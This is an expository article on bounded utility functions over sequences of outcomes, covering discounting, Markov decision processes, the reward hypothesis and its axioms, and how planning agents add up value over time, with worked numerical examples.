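# Bounded Utilities over Sequences of Outcomes: How Planning Agents Add Up Value over Time

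## Outcomes, sequences and plans

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The function is bounded if all its numbers lie between two fixed finite values. Introductions to the subject usually apply such a function to a single choice with a single result. But a planning agent's actions lead to further choices, so it has to compare whole sequences of outcomes, and it needs a way to get from the value of single moments to the value of a whole sequence.

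Economists, philosophers, operations researchers and computer scientists have all studied how agents add up value over time, but they use different words for the same things. Here, an *outcome* is the part of what happens at one step that the agent cares about. A step may be a day, a move in a game or a tick of a robot's clock. A *sequence* is an ordered list of outcomes, finite or infinite, which some authors call a "history" or "trajectory".

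### What the numbers mean

Most choices have uncertain outcomes, and the standard way to compare them is by expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet without it has utility 0, and staying dry without it has utility 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees a utility of 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

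If the three numbers are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same as before. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. Which choice is better therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers as well as their order.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s where such numbers could come from. They started with an agent's preferences among lotteries, a lottery being a list of prizes with a probability for each, and put a few conditions on them:

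- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Its preferences do not run in circles.
- A small enough change in the probabilities does not reverse a strict preference.
- If it prefers one lottery to another, it still does after someone mixes the same third lottery into both in the same proportion.

If the conditions hold, there is a utility function U such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The only functions with this property are aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any real number.

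Half of that uniqueness claim is simple arithmetic. Probabilities add up to 1, so the expected value of aU + b is a times the expected value of U, plus b, and the ranking of lotteries doesn't change. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives a short proof of the other half. If the agent prefers prize x to prize z and prize z to prize y, there is some probability λ at which the agent is indifferent between having z for sure and a gamble that gives x with probability λ and y otherwise. This λ depends only on the agent's preferences, so every utility function that fits them must put z at the same fraction λ of the way up from y to x. Two such functions can therefore differ only in the number they give to y and in the distance they put between y and x. A similar argument covers prizes better than x or worse than y.

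This is why a bounded utility can always be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If U always lies between m and M, subtracting m and dividing by M − m is a shift and a positive scaling, so it changes no choices. The walker's utilities of 0, 5 and 10 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and taking the umbrella still has the higher expected utility, 0.5 against 0.4. On this scale, a utility of 0.5 means the agent finds something exactly as good as an even chance of the best or the worst. An unbounded utility can't be rescaled this way, because multiplying an infinite range by a positive number leaves it infinite.

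People want a bound mainly because some gambles over unbounded utilities have no finite expectation. One example is the game discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. In its modern form, a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units of utility if that takes n flips. Each possible n adds 1 to the expectation, so the expectation is infinite even though every prize is finite. Many decision theorists have concluded that unbounded utilities are irrational. Others keep them and rank such gambles without assigning numerical expectations, as *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) recounts.

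### From outcomes to sequences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't restrict what a prize can be. It can be a banana, a new car, or an entire sequence of outcomes that stretches over years. We therefore need to distinguish two kinds of utility. A *step utility* is the value given to the outcome of a single step, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical feedback, this is called a reward. A *sequence utility* is the value given to a sequence as a whole.

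When the prizes are sequences of outcomes, the expected utility theorem gives a utility function over sequences, unique up to scale and shift. It does not guarantee that a sequence's utility splits into contributions from separate steps, let alone that it is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) derives such structure by adding further axioms, and the plain sum needs a stronger axiom than indifference to the past.

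Adding a constant to a sequence utility doesn't change which plans an agent prefers, but adding one to a step utility may, since the constant is counted more times in a longer sequence.

### Plans and the worlds they run in

A *plan*, called a policy in reinforcement learning, is a rule that says which action to take after every possible past. A fixed list of actions is a special case, which *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) calls a straight-line plan. An agent that knows the starting point and can predict everything that follows needs no other kind. Otherwise the agent does better with a plan that branches, such as going to the mailroom, picking up the mail if there is any, and fetching coffee if there is not. *Utility versus Reward function* points out that an agent whose utility concerns the state of the whole world still learns about that world only through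 its observations. Its plans, too, can therefore only be rules from past actions and observations to the next action.

Once an agent settles on a plan, the world does the rest, and each possible sequence has some probability of occurring. The expected utility of the plan is then the same kind of average as before:

expected utility of a plan = sum, over all sequences, of (probability of the sequence under that plan) × (utility of the sequence)

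Much of the literature gets those probabilities by describing the world as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a step utility for what happens at each step. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of an office robot that carries mail and coffee. A state records facts such as where the robot is, whether mail is waiting, and whether the robot is holding any. An attempt to move to the next room might succeed 90% of the time and leave the robot where it was the other 10%.

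The Markov assumption is that the present state contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future. Boutilier and colleagues treat this as a property of how the world is described, not of the world itself. If some piece of the past matters, the modeller can usually add it to the state, though this increases the number of states. The assumption allows simpler plans. If the agent can see the current state, and the value of a sequence is a sum over its steps, then the agent can choose each action using only the current state and the step number without losing any value.

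The job-or-training problem is a small example with all of these parts. Each day, an agent can take a job, which makes the day worth 0.5, or train, which makes it worth 0. After two consecutive days of training, every later day is worth 0.9.

| State in the morning | Take the job | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.5 today, untrained tomorrow | 0 today, half-trained tomorrow |
| Half-trained | 0.5 today, untrained tomorrow | 0 today, trained tomorrow |
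| Trained | 0.9 today and every day after | 0.9 today and every day after |

The Markov assumption requires the half-trained state. Without that state, "not yet trained" would cover both an agent with one day of training and an agent with none, and training today affects the two differently. Nothing in this world is random, so each plan leads to exactly one sequence. An agent that always takes the job gets 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and so on. An agent that trains first gets 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9 and so on. An agent that trains for one day and then returns to the job for good gets 0, 0.5, 0.5 and so on. No agent would choose this last sequence deliberately, but one that changes its mind overnight can end up with it.

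### How far ahead, and with what weight

Whether the job or the training is better depends on how many days the agent counts and how much each one weighs. The first of these is the *planning horizon*, the number of future steps whose outcomes the agent takes into account, including the step it is about to take. An agent with a horizon of 1 therefore looks only at the immediate result of its action. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Planning Horizon*, calls such an agent greedy or myopic. A doctor who has time for one test and then one treatment has a horizon of 2. Some agents look ahead a finite number of steps without knowing the number beforehand, such as a traveller who plans only as far as the destination. Others plan to go on forever, such as the part of a legged robot that keeps it upright, because its task has no end.

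The planning horizon can differ from the length of the problem. For example, an agent may plan two days ahead in a world that lasts for decades.

The second quantity is the *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a step utility. Write uₜ for the step utility at step t, and count the present step as t = 0. The discounted total is then

u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + … = Σ γᵗuₜ

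Boutilier and colleagues reward their robot at every step when no mail is waiting and it is carrying none. Suppose each such step is worth 1, every other step is worth 0, and only the first and last steps of a six-step run qualify. The plain total is 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the last step counts for 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the discounted total is about 1.59.

An agent may discount for more than one reason. Something earned early may be worth more because the agent can invest it. The robot may also break down. If it has a 10% chance of stopping for good after each step, the chance that it is still running at step t is 0.9ᵗ, so the discounted total with γ = 0.9 equals the undiscounted total it can expect to collect before it stops.

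### Three places for a bound

The phrase "bounded utility" is ambiguous once sequences come in, because the bound can sit in different places.

The bound can apply to each step, so that every uₜ lies between 0 and 1, as in the job-or-training problem. This does not bound the total. Ten days at the job add up to 5 and a thousand days to 500, so the sum can grow without limit if the number of days can. The total over n steps cannot exceed n, so dividing it by n brings it back to the range from 0 to 1, but the agent can do this only if it knows that there will be exactly n steps.

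The bound can apply to the weighted sum. If each step utility is at most 1 and the weights add up to a finite number, the total cannot exceed that number, even over an infinite sequence. Discounting works this way for any γ below 1, since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ puts it back on the scale from 0 to 1. Weights alone don't guarantee a bound, however. If the step utilities doubled at every step, the sum would grow without limit under a discount factor of 0.9, because each term would be 1.8 times the one before.

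The bound can also apply to the utility of the whole sequence, regardless of the utilities of its steps. One such utility function assigns 1 to every sequence in which the agent completes its training at some point and 0 to all others. Another adds up non-negative step utilities to get a total T, then converts it to T/(1 + T), which rises towards 1 as T grows but never exceeds it, however long the sequence. Under this second rule, a good day adds less utility the more good days came before it.

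*Utility versus Reward function* proves that a bounded reward function with discounting always has an equivalent bounded utility over whole worlds, including their histories. But a bounded utility may correspond to rewards that grow without limit, or to no reward function of the required kind. For example, suppose a sequence utility adds 0.9ᵗ for a good outcome at step t, so that its total never exceeds 10. Writing the same utility with a discount factor of 0.6 requires a step utility of 1.5ᵗ for a good outcome, which grows without limit and is close to 58 by step 10.

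## When the utility of a sequence is a sum over its steps

If an agent has a bounded utility over whole sequences of a known length, that utility can always be split into one number per step so that the numbers add up to the whole. The method is like chess commentary in which an expert estimates White's chance of winning after every move and credits each move with the change in the estimate.

### Step values from a baseline plan

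Stuart Armstrong gives the construction in *Utility versus Reward function* (2018). Choose any plan as a baseline. After each step, work out the expected utility of the whole sequence, given what has happened so far and assuming that the agent follows the baseline from now on. Write V(hₖ) for this number after a past hₖ of k steps. The value of step k is then the change in V:

r(hₖ) = V(hₖ) − V(hₖ₋₁)

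When we add up these values over n steps, every V in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only V(hₙ) − V(h₀) remains. At the end the agent has no choices left, so V(hₙ) doesn't depend on the baseline and is the utility of the sequence. The agent can't affect V(h₀). The step values therefore add up to the utility minus a constant, and the agent ranks all plans as it did before.

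In a three-day version of the job-or-training problem, the sequence utility is 1 if the agent trains on two consecutive days and 0 otherwise. The baseline is to flip a coin every morning. Three of the eight equally likely sequences contain two consecutive days of training, so V starts at 3/8.

| Sequence | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, train, either | +1/8 | +1/2 | 0 | 5/8 | 1 |
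| Job, train, train | −1/8 | +1/4 | +1/2 | 5/8 | 1 |
| Job, train, job | −1/8 | +1/4 | −1/2 | −3/8 | 0 |
| Train, job, either | +1/8 | −1/2 | 0 | −3/8 | 0 |
| Job, job, either | −1/8 | −1/4 | 0 | −3/8 | 0 |

Every total is the utility minus 3/8. Other baselines give different step values. If the baseline is always to take the job, every step is worth 0 until the second consecutive day of training, which is worth 1. If the baseline is always to train, every step is worth 0 until the day on which success becomes impossible, which is worth −1. Armstrong notes that we can also add value to one step as long as we subtract the same amount later. So when a utility can be split into step values, there is more than one correct way to split it.

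Going from step values to a sequence utility is easier than going the other way. If we have the step values for a sequence of known length, their sum is a sequence utility, and an agent that maximises the sum of step values will choose the same plans as an agent that maximises that utility.

This answer is incomplete because the step values in the table depend on the past. Training on day 2 is worth 1/2 to an agent that trained on day 1, but only 1/4 to an agent that didn't. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) consider a similar split, which credits each step with the utility of the history up to and including that step, minus the utility of the history before it. They point out that such a split trivially exists, but that a limited agent may be unable to compute it, since it would have to remember everything that ever happened to it. Armstrong's version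 also needs exact probabilities at every step, so he claims the equivalence only for an agent that makes no errors of reasoning. He suggests that in practice a utility function is more useful when we know which final results are ideal, and a reward function when we know which local moves are good.

### Sequences that never end

An endless sequence has no last step at which V must equal the utility. Armstrong shows that the construction still works if the effect of the agent's choices after step n shrinks to zero as n grows. With a discount factor γ, the value of step k becomes the change in V divided by γᵏ. Multiplying by the discount γᵏ cancels this division, so the sum telescopes as before.

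His counterexample is an agent with two actions, a and b. The utility is 1 if the agent never takes b, and 0 if it ever does. The baseline is "always b". After any finite past, the baseline takes b next, so V is 0. V was also 0 one step earlier, so every step value is 0. Every total is therefore 0 too, even for the endless run of a's, whose utility is 1. An agent that chooses by these step values has no reason to avoid b.

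The baseline "always a" works better here. V stays at 1 until the first b and then drops to 0, so the first b is worth −1, every other step is worth 0, and the plain sum ranks plans correctly. But with discounting, a first b at step k has to be worth −1/γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, that is about −194 at step 50, and the magnitude keeps growing with k.

No choice of baseline can avoid this growth. The plan of taking a for n steps and then b forever has utility 0 for every n, so its discounted total must be the same for every n. If the step utilities are bounded, this total approaches the total for "always a" as n grows, because the two plans differ only after step n and the weights there shrink to zero. "Always a" must then have the same total as the other plans, although the agent strictly prefers it. A discounted sum of bounded step utilities therefore can't represent a utility that is the same however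 late the agent switches to b, but higher if it never switches.

Boundedness can also fail in a milder way. With the earlier weights of 0.9ᵗ, raising γ from 0.6 to 0.9 is enough to keep the step utilities bounded. Armstrong's final example uses weights that shrink more slowly than any geometric sequence, so no γ below 1 is large enough. Weights of 1/t², for example, add up to about 1.64, so the sequence utility is bounded. But with γ = 0.99, the step utility for a good outcome must rise from 0.02 at step 1,000 to about 134 at step 2,000.

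### Separability and stationarity

People who talk about adding up utility over time usually mean something stronger than Armstrong's step values. They mean that each outcome has its own value, which stays the same whatever comes before or after it. Such a utility is much simpler to store. *Separability*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook on rational choice, gives the example of an agent that cares about ten independent yes-or-no matters. The agent may need a separate number for each of the 1,024 combinations, but if its values add up, 20 numbers are enough, two for each matter.

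Economists have looked for the conditions on preferences that make this possible. The main one is separability, which means that the agent's ranking of what happens at some steps doesn't depend on what happens at the others. It isn't enough for this to hold of each step on its own. The lecture notes *Separable Preferences* illustrate this with the utility x₁x₂ + x₁^x₂, where x₁ can be 1, 2 or 3 and x₂ can be 1, 3 or 5:

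| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 3 | x₂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x₁ = 2 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| x₁ = 3 | 6 | 36 | 258 |

The agent prefers a higher number at either step, whatever the other step holds, but no sum over the steps represents its preferences. Suppose one did. The pairs (2, 1) and (1, 3) both have utility 4, so raising x₁ from 1 to 2 would add as much to the sum as raising x₂ from 1 to 3. The pairs (3, 1) and (1, 5) both have utility 6, so raising x₁ from 1 to 3 would add as much as raising x₂ from 1 to 5. The pairs (2, 5) and (3, 3) would then have the same total, since each adds one improvement of the first size and one of the second to (1, 1). But their utilities are 42 and 36, so the agent prefers (2, 5). With three or more steps and a rich enough range of outcomes, a sum does exist if the way the agent trades one step off against another never depends on the remaining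 steps.

Separability alone allows a different value function at every step. A further condition, *stationarity*, relates these functions to one another. If two sequences begin with the same outcome, deleting it from both and moving everything else one step earlier doesn't change which sequence is better. The condition comes from a 1960 paper by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes as the first axiomatic development of discounted utility.

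The separable total has the form u₀(x₀) + u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + …, where the function may differ at each step. Stationarity means that u₁(x₀) + u₂(x₁) + u₃(x₂) + … ranks sequences in the same way. Two sums that agree on every ranking can differ only by a common positive factor and by constants, so each function is γ times the one before, plus a constant, with the same γ every time. Dropping the constants leaves the total Σ γᵗu(xₜ), where γ is the discount factor.

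A sum with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is separable but not stationary. Suppose two sequences start with the same outcome, and one continues with 0.5 and then 0 while the other continues with 0 and then 0.9. These continuations are worth 0.25 and 0.3, so the second sequence is better. Without the shared first outcome, the continuations start one step earlier and are worth 0.5 and 0.45, so the first is better.

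Neither condition requires the discount factor γ to be below 1. A bound on the total can require this for endless sequences, but a finite sequence has a finite total even if later steps count for more than earlier ones. *Schedules and Prioritization* (2026) gives axioms for discounted utility on finite streams, and it therefore includes an axiom that rules out indifference to timing and so keeps γ below 1.

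This economic tradition has two gaps for a planning agent. Pitis remarks that most of its results assume outcomes are certain. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* points out that the tradition also assumes any outcome can follow any other. In a Markov decision process, many sequences are impossible. For example, a robot can't arrive in the mailroom at one step and leave the kitchen at the next.

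### A multiplier for every action

Pitis instead gives the agent preferences over pairs of a state and a plan, which he calls prospects, and over lotteries among them. He argues that completed sequences are awkward to compare because they leave out what the agent would have done if things had gone differently. Plans alone are awkward too, because one plan may be better than another from one starting point and worse from a different one. He assumes that preferences over prospects don't depend on the time or on the past.

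Four of his seven axioms are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and they give a utility U for every prospect. The other three are about planning:

- If two plans lead to exactly the same course of events from some state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- The agent ranks two plans for the steps after an action in the same way just before it acts and just after, as long as it hasn't yet seen the result. This is dynamic consistency.
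- Following a plan for n steps and then switching to another one becomes, as n grows, as good as following the first plan forever. This is horizon continuity.

The last axiom excludes Armstrong's agent that must never take b. For that agent, taking a for n steps and then switching to b is worth 0 for every n, but taking a forever is worth 1.

From dynamic consistency and expected utility, Pitis derives a formula in a few lines. Fix a state s and an action a, and consider all the plans that the agent could follow afterwards. There are two ways to give these plans a utility. One is the utility of being in s, taking a and then following the plan. The other is the expected utility of following the plan from the next state s′. By dynamic consistency, both rank the plans in the same way. Since plans may involve randomising, both also rank lotteries over plans, and both do so by expected utility.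 But two expected utility functions that agree on all lotteries can differ only by a positive scaling and a shift. Call the shift R(s, a) and the scaling Γ(s, a). Then

U(s, a, plan) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U(s′, plan)

R works as a step utility and Γ as a discount factor, but both can vary with the state and action. The axioms don't require Γ to be constant.

Pitis shows with an example that the utility of a sequence sometimes can't be a sum over its steps. An agent walks along a cliff forever, on one of three parallel paths. The low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Jumping from the middle path to the low one straight away is worth 80, and doing so one step later is worth 70. Going from the high path to the middle and then to the low one straight away is worth 70, and starting one step later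 is worth 60.

Suppose a single γ fitted all of this, with one state per path. Waiting a step on the middle path first reduces a prospect worth 80 to one worth 70, so the step utility for staying there must be 70 − 80γ. Similarly, the step utility for staying on the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle path is therefore better by 10 − 10γ at every step, which adds up to (10 − 10γ)/(1 − γ) = 10 over an endless walk. So with any fixed discount factor, the middle path comes out 10 above the high one, but the agent values it 50 below. For example, with γ = 0.9 the middle path is worth −20 and the high path −30.

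With a separate multiplier for each action, the numbers fit:

| Action | R | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |

Staying on the high path forever, for instance, has a utility U that satisfies U = 25 + 0.5U, so U = 50.

An agent that always acts optimally could still get by with a fixed discount factor. Take the utility U* that the agent gets from each state if it acts as well as it can, choose any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and set the step utility to

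R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ × expected U*(s′)

Pitis proves that in the resulting "optimizing MDP" the best plan is the same as before and has the correct utility. On the cliff with γ = 0.9, the best plans from the high, middle and low paths have the correct utilities of 70, 80 and 100. But staying high and staying middle are the plans that came out at −30 and −20. The optimizing MDP is therefore safe for an agent that finds the best plan, but can mislead an agent that has to choose between two flawed plans. Pitis thinks this could be serious because humans, the only general-purpose agents he knows of, don't plan optimally.

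### Can the future count for more than the present?

The formula for U doesn't require Γ to be below 1. Richard Meyer in 1976 and Larry Epstein in 1983 reached nearly the same formula as Pitis, but because of how they used a bounded utility, they concluded that Γ can't exceed 1.

In Pitis's account of their argument, every conceivable sequence has a utility, all these utilities lie within fixed bounds, and at least one sequence τ has a utility other than 0. If Γ is 1.2 for some action in some state, then R must be 0 for that action, because otherwise repeating it forever would have no finite utility. Each repetition of the action in front of τ then multiplies the utility by 1.2, so the utility eventually passes any bound. If τ has a utility of 1, for example, the extended sequence has a utility of about 6 after ten repetitions and more than 100 after 26.

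The argument doesn't depend on R being 0. Each time we put the same action in front of two sequences, R cancels out of the difference between their utilities, and that difference grows by 20%. The utilities can therefore be bounded only if the agent is indifferent between all sequences.

Pitis replies that an agent needs no preferences about sequences that can't happen, so the argument doesn't apply to actions that can't be repeated. A chess player, for example, doesn't have to judge how good it would be to play the same opening pawn move over and over, because the rules don't allow it.

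He also changes the cliff example so that an agent trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time, and sets Γ for the attempt to 1.2. Suppose the agent keeps trying until it slips, then jumps from the middle path to the low path, a jump worth 80. Its expected utility X satisfies X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80), so X = 182.5. X is finite because the chance of still being on the high path shrinks faster with each step than the multiplier grows.

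If we want the sequence utility to be bounded, only the chess reply works, and only for steps that can't recur. On the slippery cliff, the sequence utility is unbounded. Using R and Γ, a walk in which the agent keeps its footing ten times and slips on the eleventh has a total utility of about 1,398 and a probability of 1 in 2,048, and the utility of longer walks grows without limit. Under the chess reply, an operation that doubles the value of everything after it can have Γ = 2 if each agent can have it only once. For a loop that the agent can repeat as often as it likes, Meyer and Epstein's conclusion still holds, and the product of the multipliers along the loop can't exceed 1 unless nothing that happens afterwards matters to the agent.

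### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, this subject is known as the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's proposal that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal the agent receives. Whether this is true depends on what preferences a goal may involve, and two groups have worked out the exact conditions under which it holds.

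*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, by Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh, adds one axiom at a time to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Under the first, memorylessness, an agent that prefers one lottery over continuations to another keeps that preference after any shared past that leads to the same state. The resulting formula, like Pitis's, has a reward and a positive multiplier for every transition, but its derivation needs only one extra axiom and uses ordinary finite sequences instead of prospects.

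Their axiom for a plain sum, additivity, is less intuitive to state, and it also covers cases where the shared past occurs with only some probability. Consider two gambles on a fair coin toss, involving a step t and a continuation τ. The first gives t followed by τ on heads and nothing on tails. The second gives t alone on heads and τ alone on tails. Both give the agent a one-half chance of t and a one-half chance of τ, and they differ only in whether t and τ come together. An additive agent is indifferent between them. If the multiplier of t is m, the gambles are worth ½(r(t) + m·u(τ)) and ½(r(t) + u(τ)), so indifference means that m = 1 whenever u(τ) is not zero.

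A still stronger axiom is path-obliviousness, under which only the first and last states matter. The utility of a sequence is then the number assigned to its last state minus the number assigned to its first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess as an example, and gymnastics as a counterexample because the whole performance counts. Even for chess the axiom is an idealisation, because a player plausibly prefers some winning games to others, as Schwarz observes in *Aggregating utility across time*. Armstrong's construction expresses any utility as such a difference by treating the entire past as the state, so it needs no extra axiom.

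Bowling and colleagues cover both the plain and the discounted sum with one axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It requires that when the same transition t comes before two alternatives A and B, the strength of the agent's preference between them is γ(t) times what it was, with γ(t) between 0 and 1. Strength of preference sounds as if it needed numbers already, but gambles can express it:

1/(1 + γ) chance of t then A, and γ/(1 + γ) chance of B

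must be exactly as good as

1/(1 + γ) chance of t then B, and γ/(1 + γ) chance of A.

If B is the empty sequence, with utility 0, then writing both sides as expected utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t then A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). Setting r(t) = u(t) makes this a reward plus the discounted utility of the rest of the sequence. They prove that if γ(t) may be any non-negative number, their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness. Restricting γ(t) to values up to 1, as they do, therefore builds Meyer and Epstein's conclusion into the axiom. More recent work, including *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), uses a version with one fixed γ.

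These results explain exactly why some goals have no reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had shown that such goals exist and gave efficient algorithms for deciding whether a given task is one of them. In one of its examples, a designer cares about what the agent would do in a state that it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that plans differing only in that state produce identical sequences, so anyone who cares about sequences must be indifferent between them. In another example, the designer accepts any plan that takes different actions in two states. The right action in the second state then depends on what the agent did in the first, which violates temporal γ-indifference.

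Other goals violate the older axioms. Suppose a delivery robot must make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its expected energy balance at zero or above. Option A makes one delivery and breaks even. Option B makes three deliveries but loses one unit of energy, which breaks the rule, so A is better. If each option is mixed half and half with a third option, C, that makes no deliveries and gains one unit, both mixtures satisfy the rule. The mixture with B averages 1.5 deliveries and the mixture with A averages 0.5, so the one with B is now better. This violates the independence condition, under which mixing in the same third option can't change a ranking. Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals with such constraints fall outside their account of goals and purposes.

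One could equally conclude that the account is too narrow. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a designer who writes down a reward function has accepted all five axioms, often without noticing. This rules out goals that can't be compared with each other or that have no common scale.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) work out what happens without the continuity axiom. They imagine an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than any safe lottery. Let p and q be safe lotteries, with p better than q. Continuity requires some mixture of p and the disaster to be exactly as good as q. But every mixture that contains the disaster is worse than q, and p on its own is better, so no such mixture exists. Therefore no single real number, and in particular none between 0 and 1, can be the utility of the disaster.

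The agent still adds up rewards over the steps, but each step has a list of rewards in order of priority. The agent compares expected totals entry by entry, looking at a later entry only to break ties. The discount factor becomes a matrix whose form prevents lower-priority totals from affecting higher-priority ones. In one example, an agent with four steps left gives up a high reward on one side because the other side is safer. When both directions are equally safe, it goes for the reward. Its plans depend throughout on the probability of staying safe and the expected reward.

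### The diner who dislikes repeats

The most common objection to adding up step utilities is that the value of an outcome often depends on the outcomes around it. For example, a diner might like pizza and pasta equally but dislike eating the same thing twice in a row. Over two evenings, she prefers pizza then pasta to pizza then pizza, and pasta then pizza to pasta then pasta. If her utility were a sum, the first preference would mean that pasta is worth more than pizza on the second evening, and the second preference would mean the opposite. Adding a positive multiplier for the first meal doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking of the second meals unchanged.

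This diner is not unusual. Puig (2022) describes variety-seeking as a well-documented driver of choice and says that the vast majority of models of choice over time can't account for it because they assume some form of separability. His own model relaxes that assumption. Collins, in *Delayed gratification, spread and variation*, mentions a related taste for spreading pleasures out. Some people would rather see two friends on different days than see one for lunch and the other for dinner on the same day.

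Caution about risk can create the same dependence. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between another 0 and another 1. Its score is its average total minus a penalty for variance, say three times the variance. If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. If it always chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1, with no variance, so it scores 1. The best choice therefore depends on the reward the agent has already received.

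The standard reply is to change what counts as the state. If the state includes yesterday's dinner, the diner's step utility can be 1 for a meal that differs from it and 0 for a repeat, and her utility is a sum again. If the second agent's state includes the reward it received first, its step utility can favour the opposite choice. This redescribes each step to include the part of the past that matters, without changing either agent's preferences. Bowling and colleagues suggest that if the agent can't keep track of the past itself, its designer can do so and send it the resulting rewards.

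Including past outcomes in the state greatly increases the number of states. With ten dishes to choose from, a state that includes yesterday's dinner has ten possible values. If the diner avoids anything she has eaten in the past week, the state may need ten million. If her whole past matters, the number of states grows tenfold every day. Planning methods that go through every state soon become useless.

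The reply also risks making the theory empty. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if a plan chooses each action based only on the current state, we can make it optimal by giving a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the intended action and −1 whenever it doesn't. Once the state contains the whole past, every plan without randomness is of this kind, so every such plan maximises a discounted sum of bounded step utilities. That includes the plan of training for one day and then going back to the job for good. To learn anything from the claim that an agent maximises a sum, we need to know what its step utilities are allowed to depend on.

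One way to limit this is to keep only as much of the past in the state as the agent's preferences require. Pitis suggests treating two pasts as the same state if they end in the same place and the agent ranks all future plans the same way after both. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, develops a stricter version for problems of finite length. He merges two pasts if they end in the same physical state, the agent finds any continuation equally good after both, and all this remains true after one more shared step. He proves that this is the smallest addition to the physical state that still lets the agent evaluate plans one step at a time, though the rule for combining steps needn't be a sum.

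For the diner who only minds eating the same thing twice in a row, the state only has to add her previous meal. If she cared only about how many pizzas she had eaten so far, it would only have to add that count, however long she lived. But if an agent has arbitrary preferences about its past, there may be no two pasts that can be merged into one state, and then the smallest state is the whole past.

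## Sequences that differ in length

An agent that can finish early, break down or lose its power supply has to compare sequences with different numbers of steps. If it compares them by summing step utilities, the result depends on where the zero of the step utility lies, which makes no difference when the sequences have the same length.

### The zero point

Adding a constant c to every step utility raises the total over n steps by nc. If all the sequences have the same length, their ranking doesn't change. But if the agent's actions affect n, a positive c favours longer sequences and a negative c favours shorter ones. When lengths are uncertain, a plan gains c times its expected number of steps, so the constant is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if every plan has the same expected length. Discounting shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it, since a sequence of n steps still gains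 c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹), which grows with n.

Schwarz compares a long life of eleven stages worth 1 each with a short life of a single stage worth 10. The long life has the higher total, 11 against 10. If we subtract 2 from every stage, the totals become −11 and 8, and the short life is far better. Subtracting just 0.1 makes both totals 9.9, and subtracting any more puts the short life ahead.

Adding a stage worth 0 leaves the total unchanged, so the agent is indifferent between having that stage and not having it. Subtracting 2 from the utility of every stage therefore changes the agent's preferences. A stage that was worth 1 is now worth -1, and the agent would rather stop than go through it. If an agent adds up stage utilities, its preferences between longer and shorter sequences fix the zero, and the only change we can make without altering those preferences is to multiply every utility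 by the same positive number.

Step utilities are often scaled to run from 0 to 1. When all sequences have the same length, this changes only the units, but when lengths differ, it also implies that no step is worse than stopping. If the original step utilities run from −5 to 10, a step worth −2 becomes 0.2 on the new scale, and an agent that would have stopped to avoid it now carries on.

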